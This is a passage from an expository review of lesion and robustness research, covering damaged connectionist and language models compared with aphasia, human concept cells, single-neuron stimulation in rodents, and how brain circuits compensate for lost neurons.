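Plaut and Shallice rebuilt the model with several different layouts and another training method. The pattern of errors hardly changed, as long as attractors still worked somewhere after the point of damage. More severe lesions caused more errors and raised the share of unrelated ones. They also trained a network in which abstract words had fewer features than concrete ones. In this network, damage to the direct path from letters to meanings impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, as in most patients. Severe damage to the clean-up loop impaired concrete words more, as in one unusual patient who read abstract words better.

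These networks were small and used features the researchers had chosen by hand, and Plaut and Shallice acknowledge that 40 words only crudely approximate a vocabulary. The explanation also doesn't account for three patients who made semantic errors but few or no visual ones.

Chance differences in training can also make a damaged network lose some kinds of concept more than others. After damage to the connections from the clean-up units to the feature units, Hinton and Shallice's network still read 75% of food words correctly but no more than 34% in any other category. The same damage didn't spare food words in a second copy trained from different random weights, so the first result doesn't show that food words generally depend on a different part of the network.

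It is less clear whether the type of damage matters. Plaut and Shallice got equivalent results from cutting connections, removing units and adding noise. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, found the same in a model of routine actions, except when they scaled down all the weights together. In a model of general knowledge, however, noise harmed animal names more than artefact names, while cutting connections harmed both. With another set of training items, cutting connections harmed artefact names more. The type of damage mattered in this model because the items differed statistically, for example in how many features animals and artefacts had.

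#### What an omission can hide

A concept can survive damage that prevents a response. When Hinton and Shallice removed every connection from the feature units to the clean-up units, their network gave 40% correct responses and 60% omissions. In 92% of the omissions, the activity was still closer to the right category than to any other, compared with 20% by chance. In 88%, it was closer to the right word than to the other seven words in its category, compared with 12.5% by chance. The network still had most of the meaning, but the damage had broken the loop that would have completed it.

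Damage closer to the letter units left less information about the category. Removing 30% of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units left a similar share of responses correct, 35%, but the activity pointed to the right category in only 48% of the omissions.

### Naming errors in a damaged language model

A transformer's layers run in order, once for each token, so they don't contain a loop like the clean-up units. Plaut and Shallice note that a network without such a loop can't develop attractors in their sense. But a language model still has to pick one token from its vocabulary, and damage can move its internal activity closer to a neighbouring word. Two studies in 2026 tested whether the resulting errors resemble those of people with aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage, most often a stroke.

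Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, used LLaVA 1.6, a later version of the image-and-text model that Lu and colleagues had studied. They showed it the 175 drawings from a standard naming test and asked it to name each one in a single word. The intact model named 158 correctly, and the researchers used only those drawings in the damage experiments.

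They damaged one of the language part's 40 layers at a time. A "unit" in their study is one of the 5,120 entries of the vector that passes through the layer, together with every weight in the layer that reads or writes it. They selected between 10% and 100% of these units at random and changed each of their weights *w* to

*w* × (1 + ε)

where ε is a random number with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is a violent kind of noise. Even at the lowest setting, about 18% of the affected weights change sign, and at the highest about 31% do. Forty layers, ten proportions of units and ten noise levels gave 4,000 configurations, and the researchers ran each of them with 50 different random draws.

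Many of the damaged model's errors were names of related concepts, such as "corn" for peas and "pencil" for a pen. With other damage, it called a tractor "Ideas" or produced the non-word "sassd". As the damage increased, correct answers fell from 96.5% to 0.6%. Damage to the last ten layers tended to produce related words before non-words, whereas damage to the first ten quickly led to non-words or no usable answer.

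Yang and colleagues sorted the answers into seven types, as clinicians do with patients, and compared them with the results of 278 people with aphasia. Six types occurred at rates seen in patients: correct answers, words related in meaning, words related in both meaning and sound, unrelated words, non-words and failures to answer. The seventh type, real words that only sound like the right one, made up at most 8.4% of answers, even in the most susceptible layer, but about 38% in the patients who made this error most. The researchers attribute this to the model not organising its vocabulary by sound. It often produced non-words that resembled the target, but it did not easily replace one real word with another that sounded similar.

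#### How close the match was

For each patient, the researchers searched for the damage that best reproduced the counts of the seven types. A count matched if it differed from the patient's by no more than a person's results typically vary between two sittings of the test. The best match agreed on all seven types for 79.5% of patients, but that figure is so high in large part because the researchers searched for the best fit to each patient.

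| Damage compared with each patient | At least six types match | All seven match |
|---|---|---|
| Best random draw of the best configuration | 97.8% | 79.5% |
| Median draw of the same configuration | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| Any of five lesions picked at random | 34.9% | not given |
| Any of five artificial profiles | 25.8% | not given |

The first two rows have the same layer, proportion of units and noise level. They differ only in the choice of units and the random numbers, yet the share of complete matches falls by more than half. The last two rows show that approximate matches are fairly easy to get. Five random lesions were enough to match more than a third of patients, and five artificial profiles, generated from the statistics of the model's errors, were enough to match a quarter. When only five of the seven types had to match, real lesions did no better than artificial profiles.

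The method of damage also affected the result. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, noise gave complete matches for 36.5%, while two ways of silencing units, which Yang and colleagues describe as practically equivalent, gave 26.5% and 6.7%. They suggest that graded damage resembles a stroke better than complete silencing does, but technical details probably matter too, because the two silencing methods gave such different results.

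Yang and colleagues claim only that the model's outputs correspond to the patient's, and say that this doesn't show that the same mechanism produces them. The match also covers only the number of errors of each type, so a model and a patient with ten semantic errors each may have made them on different pictures.

### Artificial aphasias compared as a whole

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They took five text-only models with about a billion parameters each and zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer. They then prompted each lesioned model to describe a scene, explain words, understand sentences or repeat something. Another language model checked the 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms of aphasia. The researchers scored 6,000 human responses in the same way, 5,000 of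 them from people with aphasia.

| Symptom | Human responses | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In a smaller set of texts that speech specialists had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched the template of a classical aphasia syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did.

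Some of these differences come from the set-up. The models always chose their most likely next token, which encourages repetition loops, as Roll and colleagues acknowledge. The model figures also include some responses from undamaged models, but this lowers the rates of all symptoms, so it can't explain why loops were four times as common in models as in people. Replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results, so the differences don't seem to come from zeroing alone.

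#### Why the two studies disagree

Yang and colleagues asked whether some lesion in a large collection resembles a given patient. Roll and colleagues asked whether lesions in general produce the mixture of symptoms found in patients. A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose 3,900 of 4,000 lesions produced only repetition, while the other 100 were spread across the range of possible mixtures of errors. Nearly every patient would have a close match among the 100, even though a typical lesion would not resemble aphasia.

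When Roll and colleagues deliberately looked for lesions that resembled a particular type of aphasia, they found some, as earlier studies had, but the resemblance was small compared with the differences in the full set of symptoms. A stronger test than searching for a match would be to choose a lesion using a patient's answers to half of the pictures, then predict the answers to the other half or how well the same patient repeats sentences. Yang and colleagues say they haven't tested their method on other language tasks.

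The tasks matter too. Someone who must name a picture in one word can't wander off topic and has little chance to get stuck in a loop. Those are the two symptoms in the table that Roll and colleagues' models showed more often than people did. Damaged models may choose wrong words much as people do but fail differently when they have to produce connected text.

The studies also differ in how much damage it took to impair a model. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after damaging a single layer, and symptoms returned only when they damaged several layers at once. Yang and colleagues severely impaired a model with a 13-billion-parameter language part by damaging one layer. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues damaged all of the layer's matrices together. Another is that their noise made the layer add wrong values to the residual stream,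 whereas zeroing a matrix mostly takes a contribution away.

### How small a lesion can be

All of these language-model experiments did far more damage than the loss of one neuron. Yang and colleagues' smallest lesion covered 512 units and altered more than ten million weights in the layer's attention matrices alone. Roll and colleagues' smallest removed a quarter of a weight matrix. The experiments show which concepts lie near one another in a badly damaged model, but they provide little evidence about how often a small fault would turn one concept into another.

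The clearest evidence that losing a single unit can turn one concept into another comes from a much older and smaller network. Plaut and Shallice describe how Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, in 1986, trained a network to turn 20 three-letter words into patterns of 30 features representing their meanings, through 20 intermediate units. They then removed the intermediate units one at a time. Only 1.4% of the responses became wrong, but 59% of those were the exact meaning of another word, and these words resembled the right one in look or meaning more often than chance would predict. Losing one unit therefore turned one concept completely into another in about one response in 120.

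Each of those units was a twentieth of its layer, while a neuron in a large language model may be one of more than ten thousand in its layer. Very small lesions can still change one concept into another in a modern model, as Arora and colleagues showed by suppressing two "Texas" neurons. But they had searched for neurons with a strong influence on that answer, and random damage would seldom hit such a pair.

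## What a handful of neurons can do in a living brain

Some neurons in the human brain seem to be as specific as the "Texas" neurons that Arora and colleagues suppressed in a language model. A single neuron may respond to pictures of a particular actress and to almost nothing else. A person who lost that neuron would very probably still have the concept of her, because many other neurons respond to it too. In small nervous systems, however, the death of one cell can end a behaviour.

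### Concept cells

Before some epilepsy operations, surgeons implant electrodes in a patient's brain for a week or so to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the tips can record the spikes of nearby neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used such recordings from eight patients to study the medial temporal lobe. This region deep in the side of the brain includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories. The researchers showed each patient about 90 pictures of people, landmarks, animals and objects, then tested several views of whatever had produced a response.

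In one patient, a hippocampal neuron fired about five spikes for each of the seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It hardly fired for the other 80 pictures, even those that showed her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient fired for photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A name looks nothing like a face, so a shared visual feature can't explain these responses. Researchers call such neurons concept cells.

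Of the 993 units in the study, 132 responded to at least one picture. Of those, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing, and only eight responded to both a person and the person's name. A "unit" is a signal the researchers treated as one source, though about two-thirds of the units could have mixed spikes from several neighbouring cells.

Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded from 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures the patients were shown, and 86 of those also responded to the matching written name. The patients had learned a story that linked several of the pictures. When they later recalled the story, concept cells in the hippocampus and the nearby amygdala fired more as the patient tried to recall the concept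 those cells responded to, even before its picture appeared.

Researchers disagree about what these neurons respond to. A recent study attributes some of the responses to visual similarity between faces. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) object that the study showed each picture only once, counted weak responses, and found responses that came too late for visual perception. Quian Quiroga helped discover concept cells, so he is not a neutral judge, but visual similarity doesn't explain why some cells respond to written names.

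### Why one cell doesn't hold a concept

A neuron that represented a concept by itself would be a "grandmother cell". The name comes from a story Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT, in which a surgeon erases a patient's concept of "mother" and then moves on to grandmothers. The surgeon in the story has to remove several thousand neurons, not just one.

Researchers find concept cells regularly, which is strong evidence against one cell per concept. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, and in a typical session researchers recorded 42 units and tested 88 pictures. If every concept had only one neuron, the chance of finding a match in a session would be about 42 × 88 / 10⁹, or one in 270,000. Researchers actually found about eight responsive units per session on average.

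Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used the same reasoning to estimate how many cells respond to a concept. They assumed that every neuron responds to the same fraction *a* of all the things a person can recognise. The probability that a neuron responds to *s* out of *S* pictures is then proportional to

*a*ˢ (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*)

They extended this to whole sessions and used 1,425 recorded units to estimate the likely values of *a*. With a strict definition of a response, the average estimate was 0.54%. At that value, about 5 million neurons would respond to a typical concept. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 different things, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

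The model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, twice as many as the researchers found, so some neurons probably respond to many more things than others. Waydo and colleagues regard their estimate of *a* as an upper limit, because the patients saw mostly familiar things and because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent. In rats, an electrode may have 120 to 140 neurons within range but pick up only one to five. If the same were true in people, and the missed neurons never responded to anything, the 5 million cells for one concept would shrink to between about 40,000 and 200,000, which is still a very large number.

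A weaker version of the grandmother-cell idea allows each concept many neurons, as long as they respond to nothing else. This is almost impossible to prove, since nobody can show a patient every concept. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that grandmother cells are common in the brain, and cites a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. But that neuron also fired, less strongly, for Whoopi Goldberg. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe another that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. If that neuron fires equally for Mr. T and Lundgren, it doesn't help distinguish them.

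The arrangement of concept cells should also limit the harm from a small injury. Neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe typically respond to unrelated things, so local damage would remove a few cells from many concepts rather than every cell from one. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes the cells for a concept as an assembly in which activity in some members activates the rest, much as a Hopfield network completes a partial pattern. Such an assembly should keep working after it loses a few members, though this remains a hypothesis.

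### The experiment nobody has done

No published experiment has removed or silenced the cells for one concept in a person and then tested whether the person still had the concept. Such an experiment would raise ethical objections, and a recording session finds only a handful of the cells that respond to a given concept, so researchers wouldn't know where the others were.

The nearest evidence comes from a patient, H.M., who lost far more than a handful of neurons. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. H.M. could no longer form new memories of events, and although he knew that he had once had a birthday party, he didn't know where it took place or who came. He did about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. Researchers later found subtle problems with his general knowledge, which they attributed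 to damage outside the medial temporal lobe.

H.M. must have lost a large share of his concept cells, yet he kept most of his concepts. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think concept cells link people, places and things into memories of events, while general knowledge depends on other parts of the cortex. On this view, someone who lost every "Jennifer Aniston" cell might still recognise her but not remember seeing her picture that morning.

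### Making one neuron fire

Researchers can control individual neurons in animals. *What do single neurons in the rat's brain contribute to movement* (Brecht, 2006) reports an experiment on the rat barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. The researchers first trained rats to break a light beam with their tongues whenever they detected a weak current that excited many neurons at once. Then they held a fine glass pipette against a single neuron and made it fire between 5 and 40 spikes. They mixed these trials at random with trials without stimulation.

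The rats responded in 25.8% of trials with single-neuron stimulation and 19.9% of trials without stimulation, a difference of about one extra response in every 17 trials. The current had no effect when it was too weak to make the neuron fire, or when the researchers applied twice as much outside the cell. The effect also disappeared during periods when the rats failed to respond to stronger stimulation of many neurons, so they probably had to be attentive to detect the stimulation of a single one.

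The effect varied widely from cell to cell. *Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation* (Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues, 2014) found that it was larger for fast-spiking neurons, which probably inhibit other neurons, than for regular-spiking ones. In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) combined the stimulation with a real whisker movement that the rats could barely feel. Stimulating most excitatory neurons made no difference to whether the rats detected the movement, except for a few neurons in the deep layers of the cortex that were especially sensitive to whisker movements.

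A single neuron's spikes only slightly affect the cells around it. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, recorded 630 nearby units in two anaesthetised rats while making single neurons fire. Fifty units changed their firing rate, compared with about 32 expected by chance.

### How many neurons a mouse can detect

In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) varied the number of neurons instead. They gave neurons in the barrel cortex of mice one protein that makes a cell fire when light hits it and another that glows when the cell is active. They could then stimulate chosen neurons with a laser and check which ones responded. The mice learned to lick for sugar water when they detected the stimulation, first of a whole patch of cortex and then of 200 selected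 neurons. In the final test, the researchers targeted groups of 5 to 200 neurons in random order and included trials with no stimulation. Just under half of the targeted neurons became active, and the researchers counted only those.

| Share of the detection curve's full range | Active neurons | Approximate number of spikes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 140 |
| 50% | 22 | 220 |
| 90% | 37 | 370 |

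Mice begin to notice the stimulation at about 14 active neurons, the study's headline figure, but they don't yet detect it reliably. Near the middle of the curve, each additional neuron raised the probability of a lick by about 5 percentage points. The results come from only six mice, but the curve was steep in individual sessions too. The number of active target neurons predicted licks far better than changes in the surrounding neurons did.

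Practice made the mice more sensitive. In a separate comparison, the detection rate rose from 17% in the first session to 28% in the second, and it rose by a similar amount whether the researchers stimulated the same neurons again or different ones. The mice had evidently learned to detect this kind of activity in general.

The rats seem more sensitive, since one neuron was enough to affect their behaviour. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest this is partly because most of the rat studies stimulated deep neurons, which carry signals out of the cortex, while the mouse study stimulated neurons nearer the surface.

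### Why a missing signal is harder to notice

An animal that can detect extra spikes from a neuron wouldn't necessarily notice if the neuron died. Making a neuron fire when nothing has touched the whiskers corrupts its signal, and the experimenter decides how strong the false signal is. Death removes only the spikes that the neuron would have sent. In *Behavioral detectability of single-cell stimulation in the ventral posterior medial nucleus*, Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single neurons in the rat thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex. Stimulation added an average of 17.8 spikes to the 2.6 that a neuron fired by itself in a fifth of a second, so silencing the neuron at rest would have been only about a seventh as large a change. The rats didn't respond even to the added spikes.

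A real touch makes the neuron fire more, but it also activates many others that carry the same information. If a mouse's decision depended on just 22 active neurons, losing one would lower the chance of detection by about 5 percentage points. A touch the mouse can easily feel probably activates far more neurons than that, so losing one should hardly affect detection.

The brain's readout may also be better at detecting changes than steady differences. Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021), in *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, simulated 2,600 neurons and tried to reproduce the behaviour of the rats, which detected irregular stimulation better than steady stimulation. A readout that added up activity over time didn't match the experiments well. One that compared current activity with activity a moment earlier matched them much better. It would respond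 to a sudden burst from one neuron but largely ignore the constant gap left by a dead one, since that gap would be present at both moments.

Adding activity doesn't always have the opposite effect to removing it. Russell, Fişek and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*, stimulated about 20 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, all tuned to the striped pattern the mice had to detect. The stimulation helped the mice detect faint patterns but made them miss more of the clearer ones, and it had no reliable effect when they were less engaged. Since adding activity can impair detection, we can't infer from a stimulation experiment that removing the same neurons would also impair it. Russell and colleagues also point out that animals can still do some tasks after researchers silence or remove the relevant cortex, although the results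 conflict. An animal may therefore be able to detect a few extra spikes in an area it doesn't need for the task.

### Neurons with no substitute

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* usually has 302 neurons, and researchers can find the same neuron in different worms. One of them, M4, drives the muscle contractions that move food through part of the worm's throat. In the 1980s, Leon Avery and Robert Horvitz killed M4 in young worms with a laser. The contractions stopped, and the worms couldn't feed properly or grow, although the rest of their nervous system was intact.

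M4 has a sister cell that normally dies as the worm develops. Avery and Horvitz also studied mutants in which this cell survives, and found that it could sometimes take over M4's function after they killed M4.

Whether a neuron is replaceable can also depend on the task. Young zebrafish have a pair of large neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of the hindbrain, which trigger a fast escape turn. In 1999, Liu and Fetcho reported that killing only the Mauthner cells with a laser impaired escapes from a touch on the tail but not from a touch on the head. When they also killed two pairs of similar neurons in neighbouring segments, the fast escapes from both kinds of touch disappeared, so the similar neurons could make up for the missing Mauthner cells only when the touch was on the head.

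A neuron is hard to replace if few others have similar tuning, or if the route to a behaviour passes through it alone. Large brains also have pathways that run through few neurons, especially near the muscles. Brecht found that each spike of a single neuron in a rat's facial nucleus, which controls the whisker muscles, causes a small twitch, usually of one whisker. The critical units in language models also seem to matter because much of the later computation depends on them, not because they represent an important concept.

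The number of similar neurons isn't enough to predict how much each one matters. Rats could detect extra spikes from some single neurons in the cortex but not, on average, from single neurons in the thalamus, even though each whisker has about 10,000 neurons in the cortex and only about 250 in the thalamus. Borst and Houweling's results suggest this is because the readout gives unusually large weight to a few cortical neurons. Losing one of those might matter more than losing a typical neuron, even with thousands of others serving the same whisker.

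## How brain circuits make up for lost neurons

When a neuron in a large brain dies, other neurons can often take over its function. In theory they could do so within milliseconds, because the dead cell no longer inhibits them. Experiments in mice show that one half of the brain can restore activity in the other half within two seconds, and that a patch of cortex can reorganise over a few days.

### Compensation without learning

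The fastest mechanism comes from a model in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016), which begins with two neurons whose firing rates add up to the strength of a signal. If one dies, the sum falls by half. Later parts of the brain could compensate by giving the survivor's spikes twice the weight, or the survivor could double its firing rate so that nothing downstream has to change. Barrett and colleagues designed a network in which surviving neurons raise their firing rates in this way without any change to the network's connections.

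The readout in their model is a weighted sum:

x̂ = Σᵢ Dᵢ · rᵢ

Here x̂ is the network's estimate of the true signal *x*, rᵢ is the recent activity of neuron *i*, and Dᵢ is the neuron's weight. Each spike raises rᵢ by 1, and rᵢ then decays until the next spike. The network's wiring keeps the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

E = (x − x̂)² + β · Σᵢ rᵢ²

The first term is the readout error. The second is a penalty on firing, which is smaller when the same total activity is spread over more neurons. The penalty is 50β for two neurons with an activity of 5 each, and 100β for one neuron with an activity of 10.

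A neuron fires only if its spike would reduce the loss. Since a spike adds 1 to rᵢ and Dᵢ to the readout, comparing the loss with and without the spike gives the rule

Dᵢ · (x − x̂) − β · rᵢ > (Dᵢ² + β) / 2

The left side corresponds to the neuron's voltage and the right side to its firing threshold. The signal excites the neuron, and the spikes of neurons with similar weights inhibit it. Excitation represents *x* and inhibition represents x̂, so the voltage reflects the error, *x* − x̂.

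Suppose the signal is 10, both neurons have a weight of 1, and β is close to zero. A neuron then fires whenever the readout drops below 9.5, which raises it to 10.5. If activity decays with a time constant of a tenth of a second, the readout returns to 9.5 after about 10 milliseconds. The two neurons therefore fire 100 spikes per second in total, and even a small penalty on firing makes them take turns, so each fires 50. If one neuron dies, the readout still reaches 9.5 every 10 milliseconds, but the surviving neuron has to fire every time, so its rate doubles from the next spike on. The penalty on firing makes the compensation slightly incomplete. With β = 0.01, the average readout falls from 9.95 to 9.90.

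Larger networks compensate in the same way. Barrett and colleagues simulated a network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons that tracked a changing signal. They removed 75% of the excitatory neurons, then also 75% of the inhibitory ones, and the readout still tracked the signal with its original weights. With fewer excitatory neurons firing, the inhibitory neurons received less input and so inhibited the remaining excitatory neurons less.

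This is closer to error correction than the counterweights in language models are, because the network compares its output with the signal and keeps firing until the two agree. It can do this without identifying which neuron died. By the same rule, if one neuron fired too much, its neighbours would fire less, as long as they received the faulty spikes too. So the network can offset some corruptions as well as erasures. But it only corrects its output against its input, so it can't restore a signal that never arrives.

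#### The recovery boundary

Compensation has a limit because a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. The network can reduce an error only if at least one surviving neuron's weight points in the direction of that error. Barrett and colleagues use the term "recovery boundary" for the point where no such neuron remains.

Suppose a network represents a position on a map with eight neurons, whose weights point north, north-east, east and so on. If the west neuron dies, the north-west and south-west neurons can compensate by each adding 0.71 times its lost activity to their own, because their northward and southward parts cancel. If those two die as well, no remaining neuron can move the estimate west, however fast it fires. The network then represents every position west of the centre as if it lay on the north–south line. Which neurons die matters more than how many, since the network could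 lose four neurons, every second one around the circle, and still represent every position.

In a simulation with 32 neurons and two signals, the readout stayed accurate after a quarter of the neurons were gone. When half were gone, including every neuron with a negative weight for the first signal, the readout failed whenever that signal was negative. The readout of the second signal was largely unaffected. Random losses rarely remove all the neurons that push the readout in one direction, so the network tolerated the loss of 70–80% of its neurons when their firing rates had no upper limit. When no neuron could exceed 80 spikes per second, it tolerated the loss of only 40–50%.

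#### Signs of it in real brains

This kind of compensation protects the readout by changing the surviving neurons' tuning. The model predicts that, on average, the remaining neurons will respond more strongly to whatever the lost neurons responded to. Many neurons may have to change. In a model of the visual cortex with 288 neurons and image patches of 12 × 12 pixels, no two neurons had similar enough weights to substitute for each other, so compensating for the loss of one took small changes in several others.

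Barrett and colleagues compared the theory with older experiments on three systems. In the cat visual cortex, researchers had used a drug to silence cells that preferred one direction of movement, and nearby cells shifted their tuning towards that direction. Goldfish with the left half of their eye-position system silenced could still hold their eyes to the right but not to the left. In cockroaches, killing one of the few neurons that signal wind direction didn't change how the others fired. The model gives the same result if each neuron covers its own quarter of the circle, because the survivors then can't reduce the error.

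The cat experiments are the most informative of the three, because a network with no compensation would also fit the goldfish and cockroach results. But the drug acted so slowly that changes in the synapses can't be ruled out, and some cells with similar preferences to the silenced ones responded less rather than more. The original model didn't reproduce that decrease, though a version with 500 neurons did in a few cells. None of these experiments tested whether compensation happens within milliseconds.

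### Recovery from the other side of the brain

The balanced network works by comparing its readout with an incoming signal. Short-term memory may have no such signal, because the brain has to hold the information after the senses stop supplying it. If damage wipes out the activity holding the information, the circuit can recover it only from another copy.

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, found that each side of a mouse's premotor cortex can hold a copy of a movement plan. This region is active before the mouse moves, and its activity differs depending on which movement is coming. The researchers used light to silence a large part of it on one side. The planning activity soon returned, including the detailed patterns specific to the coming movement. When they silenced both sides, the activity that distinguished one planned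 movement from another did not return. Each side could also keep a plan by itself after the researchers cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain.

*Sex-dependent noradrenergic modulation of premotor cortex during decision-making* reports that silencing both sides between a cue and the response reduces even highly trained animals to guessing between two choices.

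Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, followed this up by recording from both sides of the frontal cortex at once. Their mice used their whiskers to judge the position of a pole, waited 1.7 seconds, and then licked left or right for water. On each side, about 42% of the neurons classed as pyramidal fired differently on left and right trials. The researchers measured this difference, which they call selectivity, at the end of the wait, and compared it between normal trials and trials in which they had briefly silenced one side.

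| 79 sessions, 27 mice | Normal trials | After silencing one side |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity at the end of the wait (spikes per second) | 2.87 | 2.24 |
| Correct choices | 83.9% | 77.3% |

The neurons had therefore recovered to 78% of their normal selectivity before the mouse responded. Since guessing would give 50% correct, the mice kept about 80% of their above-chance accuracy.

#### Why a second copy isn't always enough

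The results varied widely between mice. In some, the plan persisted on each side while the other was silenced, and recovery was strongest in these mice. In others, silencing the left side also wiped out the plan on the right, while silencing the right hardly affected the left. After the researchers silenced the left side in these mice, selectivity didn't recover, even though both sides had held the same information beforehand.

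The left side was probably dominant because, in this task, the pole touched the right whiskers, which send signals to the left side of the brain. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right side became dominant. The same brain area can thus be more or less robust depending on what the animal has learned.

The condition resembles the one for a repetition code, whose copies must fail independently. But the two sides also have to exchange signals so that the intact one can restore the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the connection changes with the state of activity, so a healthy side can be protected from disrupted signals at one moment and send its own plan across at another. Some rule like this is necessary because two copies that disagree have no majority. Silencing is easier to correct because it removes the plan instead of replacing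 it with the opposite one.

A twin circuit also cannot compensate if the damage hits something both sides depend on. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* notes that silencing the thalamus, which exchanges signals with the cortex, makes cortical activity collapse quickly and completely. Planning also depends on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. In *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning*, briefly disturbing the cerebellar regions linked to the premotor cortex abolished selectivity in those regions, and selectivity stayed low after the disturbance ended.

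#### Taking over for longer

Other circuits can also take over while an area is still silenced. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced one side of a region of the monkey parietal cortex that is active during visual decisions. The monkeys' choices became biased, but the bias soon faded even though the region was still silent, and it was smaller in later sessions. The behaviour recovered without the silenced area, unlike in Li and colleagues' mice, where the premotor cortex recovered its own activity.

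When one side of a brain area is silenced, the intact side can change too. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, Sato silenced one side of a frontal area in mice on several days. On the first day, the mice had trouble moving their eyes towards the opposite side, but after several days they had much less trouble. Neurons on the intact side initially preferred eye movements in one direction, but this preference weakened. Silencing both sides stopped the recovered movements, so they must have depended on this area.

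Recovery from permanent injuries seems to follow a similar pattern over a longer period. *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions*, a preliminary study in macaques, found that performance on a memory task improved about eight weeks after damage to the left frontal cortex. Activity in different frontal regions also became coordinated again. After a second injury on the other side, behaviour recovered only weakly and the coordination didn't recover.

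### Representational drift

To see how a circuit repairs itself over days, researchers first need to know how much it changes without damage. Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, measured this by imaging the activity of the same neurons in the auditory cortex of mice seven times over 15 days. In each session, the mice heard 34 short sounds ten times each, including 19 pure tones and 15 more complex clips from music and animal calls. In each imaged area, only about 10–14% of the neurons responded to any of the sounds.

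The tuning of individual neurons kept changing even in nine control mice that lost no neurons. A neuron that responded to one tone on day 5 might respond to a different tone, or to none, a few days later, and a silent neuron might begin to respond. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. A neuron's tuning differed more between sessions that were further apart.

The relations between sounds were much more stable. For each sound, Noda and colleagues listed the activity of all the neurons in an imaged area, then calculated how strongly the lists for every pair of sounds correlated. They call the resulting 34-by-34 table of similarities the representational map. It hardly changed over the 15 days. Earlier work had found that this kind of map predicts which sounds mice treat as alike.

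Neurons can change which sound they prefer while the overlap between the network's responses stays the same. Suppose a network has two neurons. On Monday, sound A produces the activity (1, 0) and sound B produces (0.6, 0.8), so the overlap between the two patterns is 0.6. By Friday, A produces (0, 1) and B produces (0.8, 0.6). The first neuron has switched its preference from A to B and the second from B to A, but the overlap is still 0.6, so the network's responses to the two sounds are as similar as before.

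A fixed readout would make mistakes after such a change. If it still used Monday's patterns on Friday, it would give sound A a score of 0 for "A" and 0.8 for "B". Noda and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. They trained a decoder, a program that uses the neurons' activity to tell pairs of sounds apart. It did equally well in every session when trained and tested on the same day, but it did worse the more days there were between training and testing.

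In this area, the brain preserves the relations between patterns rather than each neuron's tuning. Later areas must either adjust to the drift or rely on something that doesn't change with it, and the experiment doesn't show which. If a neuron's tuning can change completely within days in a healthy mouse, a change in tuning after an injury doesn't by itself show that the mouse has lost a concept.

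### Killing a few dozen neurons

On day 6, Noda and colleagues used a laser to kill selected neurons in three groups of mice and gave the control group a sham procedure.

| Group | Mice | What the researchers killed | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-responsive | 10 | About 34 strongly responding neurons per mouse | Disturbed, back to baseline within 3 days |
| Unresponsive | 10 | About 35 unresponsive neurons per mouse | Largely none |
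| Inhibitory | 6 | A similar number of inhibitory neurons | Disturbed for more than 5 days |
| Control | 9 | None | None |

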